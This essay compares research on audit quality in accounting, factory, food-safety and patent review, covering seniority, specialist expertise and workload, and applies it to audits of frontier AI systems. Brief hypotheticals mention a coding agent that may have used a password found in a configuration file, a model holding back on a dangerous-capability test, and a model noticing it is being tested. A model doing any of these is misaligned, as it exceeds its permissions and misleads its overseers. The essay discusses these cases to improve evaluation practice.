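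The figures below are invented, and the formula assumes that the manager and the partner make their mistakes independently.

| Team | c | m | p | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Sharper partner | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.54 |
| Better fieldwork | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Sharper manager who also improves the fieldwork | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

In the second row, raising the partner's chance of recognising the problem by 30 points improves the audit by 9 points. In the third row, improving the fieldwork by only 20 points improves the audit by 15. Even if the partner and the manager never missed anything, P could not rise above c, which is 0.6 at the starting point.

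The formula treats managers and partners alike, so it cannot by itself explain why managers seem to matter more. The last row suggests one reason. Besides reviewing the file, managers plan the tests and supervise the juniors while there is still time to gather more evidence, so a good manager can raise c as well as m.

Another reason is that the partner may not check the work independently of the manager. A partner who reads only what the manager passes up cannot catch anything the manager overlooked. P is then just c × m, or 0.30 at the starting point, however good the partner is.

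A better partner sometimes improves an audit more than better fieldwork does. Suppose the team records the evidence of a problem 90 percent of the time, but the manager and the partner each recognise the problem only 20 percent of the time. The audit then has about a 32 percent chance of catching it. Raising the partner's rate by ten points increases that chance to about 40 percent, whereas raising the team's rate by ten points increases it only to 36 percent.

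### Junior auditors and senior clients

Junior auditors may fail to collect evidence because they do not want to bother someone important. They are often in their early twenties and spend much of their time questioning the client's senior finance staff. In *The Effect of the Social Mismatch between Staff Auditors and Client Management*, Bennett and Hatfield (2013) first surveyed junior auditors, all of whom had been in meetings where the person they were questioning seemed annoyed at the interruption.

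The researchers then ran an experiment, which they describe in IFAC's *Research Insights*. The participants were graduate students who had worked in public accounting for at least one busy season. They had to resolve discrepancies between a company's records and what its customers said they owed. An accounting professional played the company's controller, the manager in charge of its accounts, who had information that could help. Each participant decided whether to ask the controller for it.

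Of the participants, 83 percent chose a face-to-face meeting when the controller was close to them in age and experience, compared with 35 percent when the controller was older and more experienced. In a third version, the older controller also tried to undermine them, for instance by saying that the matter was very simple. This made no further difference, so a polite senior client may discourage questions as much as a rude one.

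Some participants could email their questions instead. With an older controller, 69 percent of this group asked for more evidence, about twice the share who did so in person. Bennett and Hatfield point out that email loses some of what a junior could learn in conversation, such as whether the controller hesitates.

About half of the participants who did not collect all the evidence wrote up their work in a vague or inappropriate way. Bennett and Hatfield think this would make a manager reviewing the file less likely to notice that evidence was missing.

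If asking the question is how the evidence gets into the file, these percentages can stand in for c. With m and p both at 0.5, the chance of catching the problem is about 62 percent with a controller of similar standing, 26 percent with a senior one, and 52 percent with a senior one who takes questions by email. A perfect manager and a perfect partner could raise the 26 percent only to 35 percent.

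Random assignment makes it fairly clear that the controller caused the difference, whereas the studies of partners and managers leave the cause less certain. But the senior controller was older, more experienced and more knowledgeable, so the experiment can't show which of these traits mattered. Real juniors also have a manager who will ask why the work is incomplete, so the effect could be smaller in practice. Cahyonowati and Darsono, in *Pengaruh Auditor-Client Social Mismatch dan Tipe Supervisor terhadap Kualitas Audit*, report an effect in the same direction among accounting students in Central Java, although students are even further from a real engagement.

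Bennett and Hatfield suggest training juniors for these encounters and sending someone more experienced along when they question the client. The second suggestion would again put a senior person in the fieldwork, who can affect what the team collects.

### Advisory boards and junior evaluators in AI

An organisation that audits AI companies can look senior by recruiting a famous advisory board. Suppose, again with invented figures, that eminent advisers read one organisation's draft reports, while recent graduates build the tests and read the transcripts. The advisers would recognise a problem 90 percent of the time and the manager half the time, but the testers record the evidence in only 40 percent of cases, so the organisation catches 38 percent of problems. A rival has no famous names, and its advisers and manager each recognise a problem half the time, but its experienced testers record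 the evidence in 70 percent of cases, so it catches about 53 percent. Nothing in the accounting research suggests that a distinguished reviewer makes up for weak testing.

Fame may help in ways that the formula leaves out. A well-known adviser might persuade a developer to grant better access, which would raise c, or might refuse to soften a finding when the developer objects. That would be a good reason to have such an adviser, provided that the adviser actually does these things and isn't just listed on a website.

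Rank is also a poorer guide to skill in AI than in accounting. An audit manager has usually spent years doing the work that juniors do. An eminent AI researcher may never have run an evaluation of a modern coding agent, while someone three years out of university may have run dozens. The closest equivalent to a good audit manager is probably someone who has done many evaluations, still reads transcripts, and has the authority to order more tests. Involving that person early also matters, because there may be no time in the week of a model's launch to rebuild a test environment that never worked.

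Junior evaluators may find it harder to press a client than junior accountants do, because the researcher they are questioning may have built the model, and may even have invented the method used to test it. Evaluators may also hope to work at the company one day. Suppose an evaluator notices that a log stops halfway through a run, and a senior researcher says this is normal. The evaluator could ask for the missing part, or could write "logs reviewed, no issues" and move on. If the evaluator moves on, whoever reviews the report would have no reason to suspect a gap.

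Some features of AI companies should make this easier. Many of their senior researchers are young, so the age gap may be small, and much of the work already happens in writing, which helped the students in the experiment. An evaluator could also keep a shared list of every question put to the developer, with each answer or refusal. The reviewer would then see which questions the developer hadn't answered, but not which ones the junior was too shy to ask. To find those, an experienced tester would have to read some of the raw logs without relying on the junior's account.

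## What specialist knowledge adds

An experienced tester who reads the raw logs will notice a gap only if she knows what a complete log looks like. That knowledge can come from three kinds of expertise, which studies often lump together. The first is general auditing skill, which includes planning tests, keeping records and following up evasive answers. The second is knowledge of the client's field, such as how banks lend or how coding agents go wrong. The third is knowledge of the particular client, including which of its engineers give straight answers.

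In the invented case, the coding agent opened a configuration file and logged in to a database forty steps later. A tester with audit skill would check that she had the whole transcript. If she knew the field, she would also know that configuration files often contain passwords. If she knew the client, she might know that this developer's logging tool cuts off long files, so the password could have been in the part she never saw.

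Knowledge of the client came out best in the American studies of partners and managers. The value of industry knowledge is less settled.

### Knowledge of the client's industry

Industry knowledge might first help auditors decide where to look for errors. Low (2001), in *Coping With Identified Budgetary Time Constraints*, compared auditors whose industry background matched the client's with auditors whose background did not. The matched auditors made more discerning risk assessments, coped better with a tight time budget, and revised the audit plan more appropriately. These are planning judgments, though, and better plans do not always lead auditors to find more errors.

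In *Do Audit Teams Affect Audit Production and Quality?*, Cahan, Che and colleagues (2022) studied one Big Four firm's records of the hours each team member worked. Teams with more industry knowledge on average put in more effort, but the evidence on whether they cost more per hour was mixed.

Audit quality depended on the specialists' seniority. Teams with at least one industry specialist in the senior ranks and at least one in the junior ranks produced better audits than teams with no specialists. Teams with specialists at only one level did not differ significantly in quality from teams with none.

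A team catches a problem only if the fieldwork records the evidence and the reviewer recognises it, so using specialists for both steps can add more than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose each step succeeds half the time, so the team catches 25 percent of problems. If a specialist raises either rate to 80 percent, the team catches 40 percent, a gain of 15 points. With specialists in both steps, it catches 64 percent, a gain of 39 points rather than 30.

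By this reasoning, an unbalanced team should still do somewhat better than one without specialists. Cahan and colleagues found no such difference, but they may have missed a small one. The advantage of balanced teams may also come partly from their offices. An office that can put specialists at both levels of a bank audit probably audits many banks, so its other staff will have learned something about banking too.

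### Simple and difficult problems

*Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting* (Aobdia, Siddiqui and Vinelli) offers a reason why expertise might matter in some audits and not in others. A credence good is a service whose buyers can't judge how much of it they need, so they rely on the seller to tell them. Car repairs are an example, because the mechanic who diagnoses the fault also sells the repair. In the model, a client has a problem that is either simple or difficult, and doesn't know how much effort it will take to solve. Less qualified experts solve simple problems as well as the best experts do, but they do worse on difficult problems.

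A simplified version shows what the client should be willing to pay:

*extra fee worth paying = q × (h − l) × L*

Suppose either expert can solve an easy problem, but the better one has a 90 percent chance of solving a difficult problem and the lesser one has a 60 percent chance. If the client would lose $10 million when a problem goes unsolved, and there is a 10 percent chance that the problem is difficult, the better expert is worth an extra $300,000. If the chance of a difficult problem rises to 40 percent, the better expert is worth an extra $1.2 million. The client has to choose before knowing whether the problem is difficult, so in the first case nine out of ten clients who hire the better expert pay for skill they turn out not to need.

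Aobdia and colleagues tested the model on partners at the Big Four's US firms and found that clients of industry specialists paid higher fees even for simple audits. The premium was larger in industries with more difficult audits. Specialist partners were associated with fewer restatements, but only in difficult audits.

In an earlier draft, *Does Engagement Partner Perceived Expertise Matter?*, Aobdia, Siddiqui and Vinelli (2016) pooled simple and difficult audits from 2008 to 2013 and reached a bleaker conclusion. Fees were 11 percent higher when the partner's specialisation was one standard deviation higher, partly because of a higher hourly rate and partly because the team worked more hours. Yet they found no link between specialisation and restatements, accruals, inspection findings or how often companies narrowly avoided reporting a loss. They suspected that specialists were selling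 unnecessary work.

Pooling simple and difficult audits can easily hide a benefit that exists only in the difficult ones. Suppose 2 percent of simple audits lead to a restatement whoever is in charge, while putting a specialist in charge of difficult audits cuts their rate from 6 to 4 percent. If one audit in five is difficult, the overall rate falls only from 2.8 to 2.4 percent, a difference that researchers would struggle to detect. A result that appears only after researchers divide up the data deserves some caution, but here the model is a good reason for the division.

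Aobdia and colleagues also found in their draft that a partner's claim to specialise in a client's industry had no meaningful link to fees, hours or quality. About 90 percent of clients had a partner who made this claim. The researchers had to measure specialisation from the partners' previous audits instead. Anyone choosing an AI evaluator could similarly ask which systems its staff have tested, at least until there is an accreditation for AI auditors to rely on.

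In a frontier AI audit, almost any careful person can check whether a developer published the safety policy it promised, but even specialists find it hard to tell whether a model did badly on a test of dangerous abilities because it lacked them or because it held back. Having specialists do both tasks would be wasteful, but someone has to recognise which tasks are hard.

### How accounting firms share their experts

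Large accounting firms deal with this by keeping a group of technical experts whom any team can consult. The group is usually called the national office, though most of its experts now work from local offices. Sherwood, Minutti-Meza and Zimmerman (2024), in *Auditors’ National Office Consultations*, read the internal rules of the six largest firms, interviewed 15 partners, directors and senior managers, and analysed 3,098 audits that the PCAOB inspected between 2006 and 2018.

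Each firm has a list of topics on which audit teams must consult the national office. On other topics, the engagement partner and the quality reviewer decide whether to consult, based on how complex, contentious, subjective, material or unfamiliar the issue is. In a formal consultation, the team sends a written memo of the facts and agrees on a conclusion with the national office. The national office then signs off the conclusion, which goes into the audit file. Teams may also ask for informal advice, but they may not cite it to support the audit opinion.

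Sherwood and colleagues found that 73 percent of the audits had a formal consultation. National office staff charged an average of 32 hours to an audit, with a median of 12. The average audit took 5,218 hours, so these experts supplied about 0.6 percent of the hours. Of 533 audits with recorded consultation topics, 38 percent had consultations only on auditing, 26 percent only on accounting and 36 percent on both.

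Partners told the researchers that consultations help them get the right answer, and that the firm cannot put all the blame on a partner who followed the national office's advice. They also complained that the process has become formulaic. Firms keep adding compulsory topics and rarely remove any. Some partners felt the national office was taking decisions away from them, and clients sometimes ask what the audit team is for if it has to consult on everything. Partners may also avoid a voluntary consultation because asking for help can look weak, or because the client wants to file its accounts on time.

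There is little evidence that consultations improve audits. Audits with a consultation were no less likely to have an inspection finding or a later restatement than audits without one. Audits with more national office hours had fewer inspection findings, but this association was only weakly significant (p < 0.10), and they did not have fewer restatements. These results may understate the benefit of consulting, since teams consult more on complex and risky clients. Sherwood and colleagues tried to adjust for this using 21 client and audit characteristics, but these predicted only moderately well which teams would consult.

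The results may also be modest because national office experts, like partners who only review the file, depend on what the team tells them.

An AI evaluator with one biologist or one specialist in model deception could share that person's time in a similar way. A short list of topics on which testers must consult the specialist would probably be worth some irritation, because the junior testers who most need advice may not realise it. The list could include any result that depends on whether the model detected that it was being tested. Someone would also have to remove topics as they became routine, which the accounting firms seem to find difficult.

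### Experience and training in factory audits

Factory inspections provide a larger test of auditing skill. After scandals over working conditions, many multinational companies began paying auditors to check their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, locked exits and pay below the minimum wage, and recorded an average of 6.5 per audit.

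Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare different teams at the same factory. Managers at the auditing company said they assigned auditors mainly based on language, availability and the need for a qualified leader on each team. This makes it less likely than in accounting that the best auditors were sent to the worst factories. The researchers also controlled for the year and the number of previous audits at the factory, because factories tend to fix problems over time.

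| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
| --- | --- |
| Each extra in-house training course | about 0.14 more |
| Team member with a graduate degree | no significant difference |
| Team member who had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |

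Teams also recorded more violations when their longest-serving member had more years at the company, but each further year added less. The coefficients imply that a team would record about 20 percent more violations if that member had five years at the company instead of one. Going from five years to nine would add only about another 6 percent. Experience may therefore matter a good deal early in a career and much less later, which is consistent with financial auditing, where a partner's extra years show no clear benefit.

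The in-house courses taught practical skills, such as how to spot a doctored payroll, and seven extra courses were associated with about one more recorded violation per audit. The comparison with graduate degrees is less informative than it looks, because 87 percent of teams had nobody with a master's degree. Still, a doctorate in machine learning may not make someone good at reading transcripts.

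The finding about returning auditors seems to contradict the financial studies, in which knowing the client helped. Short and colleagues suggest that auditors who return to a factory look where they looked last time, and may have grown friendly with the managers. Knowing the place may also help less in a factory audit, which mostly relies on a checklist, than in an audit of a multinational's accounts. A frontier AI company is probably more like the multinational in this respect, but its auditors could still fall into habits or make friends with the staff.

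The study's main weakness is that it counts the violations auditors recorded but has no record of how many existed. A team that records more may be more observant or just fussier. Short and colleagues point out that new government inspectors tend to cite everything because they cannot tell which violations are dangerous, while experienced ones let some go. If factory auditors do the same, the counts understate the benefit of experience.

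It is also unclear why women and mixed teams recorded more. Auditors told the researchers that factory workers, most of them women, talked more openly to women. That explanation would not apply to testing software, although it might apply to interviewing a developer's staff. Evidence on the mix of people in financial audits is inconsistent. One study in the review by Cameran and colleagues linked better audits to leading auditors who shared an educational background, and another linked them to signing auditors with diverse backgrounds and skills.

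### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed an unusually direct comparison of two reviews of the same AI audits. The law forbids employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, women have an impact ratio of 0.75. Employers must post a summary of the results online.

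It takes more knowledge to notice that the figures come from unsuitable data, or that the auditor was not independent of the company, than to check that 30 divided by 40 is 0.75, which anyone can do.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting.

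Assuming the 17 potential violations include the one that the department found, the department's detection rate was about 6 percent if all 17 were real and 20 percent if only five were. Nobody has established which figure is closer, and the department declined to investigate all of the potential violations.

In June 2025, the department's commissioner had already told a city council committee that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The administration that passed the law had given the department no new resources to make up for this lack of expertise, but the department had consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when writing its rules.

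DLA Piper reports that the department did not consult that office about possible violations or use its own formal enforcement workbook. The office was the equivalent of an accounting firm's national office, but nothing required reviewers to consult it. A list of topics on which consultation was compulsory, like those audit partners complain about, might have helped. The unused workbook also suggests that a lack of expertise was only part of the problem, since following a written procedure takes time and discipline more than knowledge of AI.

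Mayuga told the committee that few people had complained about the law. But when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The people answering may not have known what an automated employment decision tool was or who dealt with it, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence of how many employers break the law.

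The department replied to the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells AI audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff across its divisions, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to set up a process for finding violations itself instead of waiting for complaints.

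### The skills a frontier AI audit needs

A bias audit under Local Law 144 covers one tool and a few ratios. Brundage and colleagues want a frontier AI audit to cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They want auditors to examine the company's software, computing hardware and decision-making, and to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. The hypothetical audit of the coding agent shows how these four fields differ.

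| Field | A question the specialist would ask | What others might overlook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI evaluation | Did the agent have a real chance to use the password? | It may have behaved well only because it crashed first |
| AI safety | Did the agent recognise that it was in a test? | A passing remark in its reasoning may reveal that it did |
| Security | Who could have changed the logs? | A log can look complete and still be false |
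| Governance | Who can approve a launch after a failed test? | A safety committee may never have stopped one |

Someone who judges whether a chatbot encourages self-harm should probably have clinical experience, and auditors with access to a model's internal workings need people who can interpret them. Few organisations could employ all these specialists, so Brundage and colleagues suggest using subcontractors and consortia.

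Splitting the work among specialists creates a new risk, because some problems are visible only when their reports are read together. The security subcontractor might report, as a minor point, that engineers can edit old logs, while the evaluation subcontractor might base its whole conclusion on those logs. Each report would be accurate, but together they would mean that nobody knows whether the agent misused passwords.

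Suppose a system has 30 flaws, of which 24 each lie within a single specialist's field and six lie between fields. If the specialists catch 80 percent of the flaws in their own fields and none of the others, they find about 19, or 64 percent. A lead auditor who catches half of the flaws between fields brings the total to about 22, or 74 percent. That adds more than raising the specialists' detection rate from 80 to 90 percent would.

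The obvious model for a lead auditor is the engagement partner in a financial audit, who is responsible for the overall conclusion. As well as combining the four reports, a lead auditor with that responsibility would have to ask each subcontractor what it had assumed about the others' work, and order more tests when the answers conflicted. She would need to know enough about each of the four fields to recognise when a minor point in one report undermines the conclusion of another, though she would not need to be the best specialist in any of them.

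Before signing a contract, the lead auditor should also ask who will do each subcontractor's fieldwork, because Cahan and colleagues' results suggest that specialists at only one level of a team may add little.

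## How workload affects detection

A team with the right specialists at every level can still miss a problem if nobody has time to look for it. Long hours may leave a tester too tired to read the day's last transcripts carefully. If she works on several systems at once, she may forget which developer's logging tool cuts off long files. And when several developers have the same deadline, her organisation may have to assign fewer experienced people to each system, even if nobody works overtime.

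A remedy for one of these pressures can make another worse. A ban on overtime, for instance, reduces fatigue but leaves fewer hours available when deadlines clash.

In accounting, long hours, parallel jobs and clashing deadlines tend to occur together. More than 65 percent of US listed companies and over 90 percent of Korean ones end their financial year in December, according to Heo, Kwon and Tan (2021) in *Auditors' Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality*. Their auditors therefore do the final fieldwork for most clients in the same few weeks or months, called the busy season. Some pressure may help. Under the Yerkes–Dodson law, an old rule in psychology, performance rises with stress up to a point and then falls, so extra work harms performance only if auditors are already past that point.

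### Long hours and parallel jobs

Auditors think their busy-season workloads reduce audit quality. Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction*, surveyed 776 current and former auditors, who reported working about 65 hours a week in the busy season and 80 at its peak. On average, they believed that quality starts to fall beyond 60 hours. Of those who gave examples of how workload pressure affects quality, 87 percent described harm, such as shortcuts, less scepticism towards the client and difficulty keeping good staff. Most blamed deadlines and staff shortages.

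Only 12 of the respondents were partners, and four-fifths came from the two lowest ranks. Junior staff know whether they took shortcuts but are less likely to know whether a shortcut led to a missed misstatement.

*How do team workloads and team staffing affect the audit?* (Christensen, Newton and Wilkins, 2021) used internal data from one of the largest global accounting firms and found lower audit quality where workloads were higher. The most junior team members drove the effect. Quality suffered both when they worked long hours and when they were assigned too many clients. According to Florida State University's *Managing employee turnover, workload at auditing firms key to maintaining quality* (2021), junior auditors' errors rose sharply once they worked more than 55 hours a week. Most firms require at least 55 hours in the busiest weeks.

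I would not read much into the exact figure, 

because the firms' own minimum means that weeks above and below 55 hours probably differ in other ways. A client whose accounts are in a mess can also cause both the overtime and the errors. But it makes sense that tired juniors do the most damage, since reviewers cannot recover evidence that nobody recorded.

Christensen and colleagues also looked at continuity, the share of a team that worked on the same client the year before. Audits with more continuity were better, more efficient and more profitable. Workload and continuity affect each other, because overworked people leave and their replacements need time to learn the client. Newton told his university that workload is a major reason people leave audit firms.

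Suppose a tester has 650 transcripts to read in a week and reads ten an hour. She recognises 80 percent of the problems she reads in her first 55 hours and 60 percent after that. If she stops at 55 hours, she leaves 100 transcripts unread and catches about 68 percent of all the problems. If she works 65 hours, she catches 77 percent. Two testers who split the transcripts catch 80 percent. Overtime is therefore better than leaving transcripts unread, unless the tiredness carries over into the next week, but worse than having another tester.

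### When clients share a deadline

López and Peters (2012), in *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, measured how much an audit office's deadlines overlap. Their compression ratio is the office's fees from clients whose financial years end in the same month, divided by its total fees for the year. An office that earns $30 million of its $40 million in fees from clients with December year-ends has a ratio of 0.75 for December.

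A study of 8,384 firm-years (each one company in one year) from 2006 to 2009 found that companies with December year-ends had larger discretionary accruals and were more likely to meet or beat certain earnings targets. This may mean that managers had adjusted the figures to reach those targets. Both patterns were stronger when the auditor's workload was more compressed.

The compression result is that the accounts of a company that closes its books in December look worse when its auditor has many other December clients. Any differences between December companies and others would not easily explain this pattern. But the ratio is a crude measure of workload, because fees depend on bargaining as well as work, and an office with a high ratio may still spread its fieldwork over three months.

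Heo and colleagues could measure workload more directly because a Korean law requires auditors to disclose their fieldwork dates and the hours worked by each rank. They studied 1,016 audits of listed companies' 2014 accounts. They counted a date as busy for an audit firm if more than 20 percent of its clients had fieldwork under way, and the firm's busy season ran from the first busy date to the last. An audit counted as a busy-season audit if at least 70 percent of its fieldwork fell within that period. PwC's Korean firm, for example, had 276 clients, so a date was busy if at least 56 audits were under way. Its busy season ran from 26 January to 13 February 2015 and peaked at 97 simultaneous audits.

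| Average per audit | Busy season (671 audits) | Other times (345 audits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts with an error that the company later corrected | 14.8% | 10.1% |
| Days of fieldwork after the year-end | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Senior auditors' hours after the year-end | 305 | 329 |
| Junior auditors' hours after the year-end | 114 | 111 |
| Engagement partners' hours after the year-end | 35 | 39 |

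"Senior auditors" here means everyone below partner with more than three years' experience, a wider group than the middle managers in the American studies. Audit firms assigned about as many people to busy-season audits as to others, but senior auditors spent fewer hours on them. The difference was only about 7 percent and was weakly significant after the researchers controlled for differences between clients and firms. Heo and colleagues estimate that senior auditors worked 12.4 hours a day during busy-season fieldwork. The estimate is probably too high because it assumes that they did all their year-end work on fieldwork days.

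Busy-season audits also had larger discretionary accruals, but the gap was smaller when senior and junior auditors spent more time on the audit. More hours from engagement partners, quality reviewers or outside experts did not narrow the gap, and neither did hiring a firm that specialised in the client's industry. Reviewers said they spend longer on audits with complicated problems, so their hours may look less useful than they are. But extra hours at any rank made no detectable difference to later corrections.

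Early work helped more consistently. When auditors did a larger share of the work before year-end, the busy season reduced audit quality less, whether the researchers measured quality by accruals or later corrections. Yet firms did no more early work for busy-season clients than for others, even though they knew about the heavy workload months ahead.

An important weakness of the Korean results is that Heo and colleagues no longer found a busy-season effect when they excluded errors too small to be material. The sample may be too small to show one, since only 91 companies corrected a material error. If the busy season raised material errors in the same proportion as all errors, a simple comparison of this size would detect the difference less than half the time. Busy auditors may also let small errors through but still catch the large ones.

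A working paper on US audit offices, *Workload Leverage and the Effect on Audit Quality*, measures audit quality by restatements and missed control weaknesses instead of accruals, and workload by the assets each office audits per employee. Outside the Big Four, the odds of a misstatement rose by 2.5 percent with each standard deviation of extra workload. If 5 percent of accounts contained a misstatement, one standard deviation of extra workload would raise the share to only about 5.1 percent. At the Big Four, heavier workloads were associated with worse audits only for smaller listed clients, which have later filing deadlines. One explanation is that Big Four staff tire later in the season, but Heo and colleagues found similar effects at large and small firms.

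### Reasons to doubt that busy auditors do worse

Goodwin and Wu (2016), as described by Heo and colleagues, argue that audit partners choose how many clients to take on. Each takes as many as they can handle, so a partner who can handle eight audits takes eight. In equilibrium, busier partners do no worse than others, so a researcher who compares them finds no link between workload and quality.

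This is a good explanation of why studies might find no effect, but it does not show that extra work is harmless. If the firm gave three more clients to the partner who can handle five, the quality of that partner's audits would probably fall. The argument also applies poorly to junior auditors, who usually work on whatever their managers assign.

Pacheco Paredes and Wheatley (2019), in *The effect of changing fiscal year-ends on audit fees and audit quality*, compared audits before and after companies moved their year-end. When a company moved to a quieter period for its auditor, audit fees fell and the audit took less effort, but quality did not change. This is a more direct challenge to the idea that the busy season itself does much damage, because quality should then have improved after the move.

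At least two explanations could reconcile this result with the other studies. Rested auditors may have done the same job in fewer hours, which lowered the firm's costs but did not improve its audits. Or the companies that changed their year-end may also have changed other things, such as their owners or accounting systems. Even if one of these explanations is right, the result and the lack of an effect on material errors in Korea together suggest that accounting firms can absorb a good deal of predictable pressure before serious mistakes become noticeably more common.

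### Food inspectors at the end of the day

Food inspections offer a clearer test because inspectors work alone and visit several places in a day. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) analysed 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, one Illinois county and one New Jersey county. It compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment on different days, so a permanently dirty kitchen or a permanently strict inspector could not explain the results.

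Ibanez and Toffel found that inspectors cited 3.15 percent fewer violations with each additional inspection that day, and 5.07 percent fewer when a visit seemed likely to run past their usual finishing time. The researchers assume that inspectors do not invent violations, so they interpret the drop as violations that inspectors missed or let go. Both are failures of oversight, but tiredness probably better explains the missed violations, while inspectors may let violations go more to avoid an argument with the owner late in the day.

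The past records of the places inspected show no meaningful sign that inspectors saved the cleanest ones for last. Places where visits were at risk of overrunning had averaged more violations at their previous inspection, 3.1 against 2.3 elsewhere. Kitchens might get cleaner as the day goes on, so the researchers controlled for broad periods of the day. When they controlled for each hour instead, the effect of overrunning was no longer significant, partly because the hour largely determines whether a visit will overrun. The evidence on the order of visits is therefore stronger than the evidence on overrunning.

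The effects are real but modest. If each extra visit had the same effect, an inspector's fifth visit of the day would yield about 12 percent fewer citations than the first. But most inspections came early in the day's sequence, so removing the effect of earlier visits would raise total citations by only 3.1 percent. Removing the effect of late finishes would add 1.4 percent.

An inspector's previous visit also affected how many violations they cited at the next one. Each violation at one establishment raised the number cited at the next by about 1.5 percent, and inspectors cited about 8 percent more after visiting a place that had become clearly worse. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the published version of the study, Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11 percent more violations if these carry-over effects doubled and the daily schedule had no effect.

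An AI tester who has read forty harmless transcripts in a row may stop expecting to find problems. A supervisor could mix in a few transcripts with known problems, which might keep the tester alert and would also show how many of them she misses late in the day.

### Patent examiners with less time per case

The food inspectors' schedules affected how tired they were, but not the time allotted per case. By contrast, the US Patent Office gives each examiner a target number of hours per application and reduces it with promotion, on the theory that experienced people work faster. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied the effects of this reduction in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, using 1.4 million applications.

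The patent office presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner must grant the patent unless they set out a reason to refuse it. An examiner who runs out of time therefore ends up approving the application, just as an auditor who fails to find a misstatement ends up approving the accounts.

Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners do not systematically get the easy ones. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through their promotions. The hours in the table are for artificial intelligence applications, which get some of the most generous time allowances, while the grant rates cover all fields.

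| Grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Same, after separating out years of experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 points | 1.6 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 points | 3.2 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |
| GS-13 with partial signing authority | 25.3 | 16.1 points | 7.7 points |
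| GS-14 | 23.4 | 19.0 points | 10.8 points |

Halving the time examiners had to review a patent application raised the grant rate by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. Owners were less likely to renew the resulting patents, and later patents generally cited them less, which suggests that the extra patents were weaker.

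As examiners are promoted, their time allowance changes, but they also gain experience, and at the top grades they no longer need a colleague to sign off on their work. Frakes and Wasserman could partly separate these influences because examiners spend different lengths of time at each grade, and because grant rates also rose after the earlier promotions, which bring no new signing authority. In a comment to the Patent Office, however, they warned that separating promotion from experience is very difficult, especially at the lower grades, where examiners tend to stay briefly.

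Examiners granted about 68 percent of applications and refused 32 percent. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours as a GS-7 examiner, the grant rate would fall by about 14 points, raising refusals to 46 percent. If all of those refusals were correct, the office currently catches roughly 70 percent of bad applications (32 out of every 46). The true figure could be higher, since some of the extra refusals might be mistakes, or lower, since even 45 hours may not be enough to catch every bad application.

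This evidence that time pressure causes people to miss things is stronger than the evidence from the accounting studies, and the effect is much larger than the one Ibanez and Toffel found. It also complicates the case for hiring experts, because an organisation that recruits an experienced tester and then gives her half the time may lose much of the benefit of her experience. The Hamilton Project (2023) reports that Frakes and Wasserman want the Patent Office to allow more time per application, particularly for examiners at the higher grades.

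In AI evaluations, as in patent applications, approval is usually the default, so the developer can launch if testers report no serious problem by the deadline. Time pressure would do less harm if the developer had to wait for testers to conclude that the testing was adequate, because a rushed team could withhold that conclusion.

### AI releases that bunch together

AI developers have no common year-end, but one company's launch can prompt a competitor to bring its own forward. An evaluator that works for several developers can therefore face a busy season at any time of year. The Korean definition is easy to apply here because it counts overlapping jobs. An evaluator with 12 clients would count as busy on any date when it was testing systems for three or more of them. It could identify those dates from its own timesheets and check whether its teams recorded fewer problems on them.

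The pressure of testing at short notice may do more harm than an accountant's busy season. *Workload Leverage and the Effect on Audit Quality* describes a theory that people cope better with stress they can predict. An accountant knows years ahead that February will be busy, and her firm can hire for it. An AI evaluator may learn of a launch shortly before a brief testing window opens, and a small organisation has few staff to move from other work. However, a two-week testing rush may exhaust people less than a three-month busy season.

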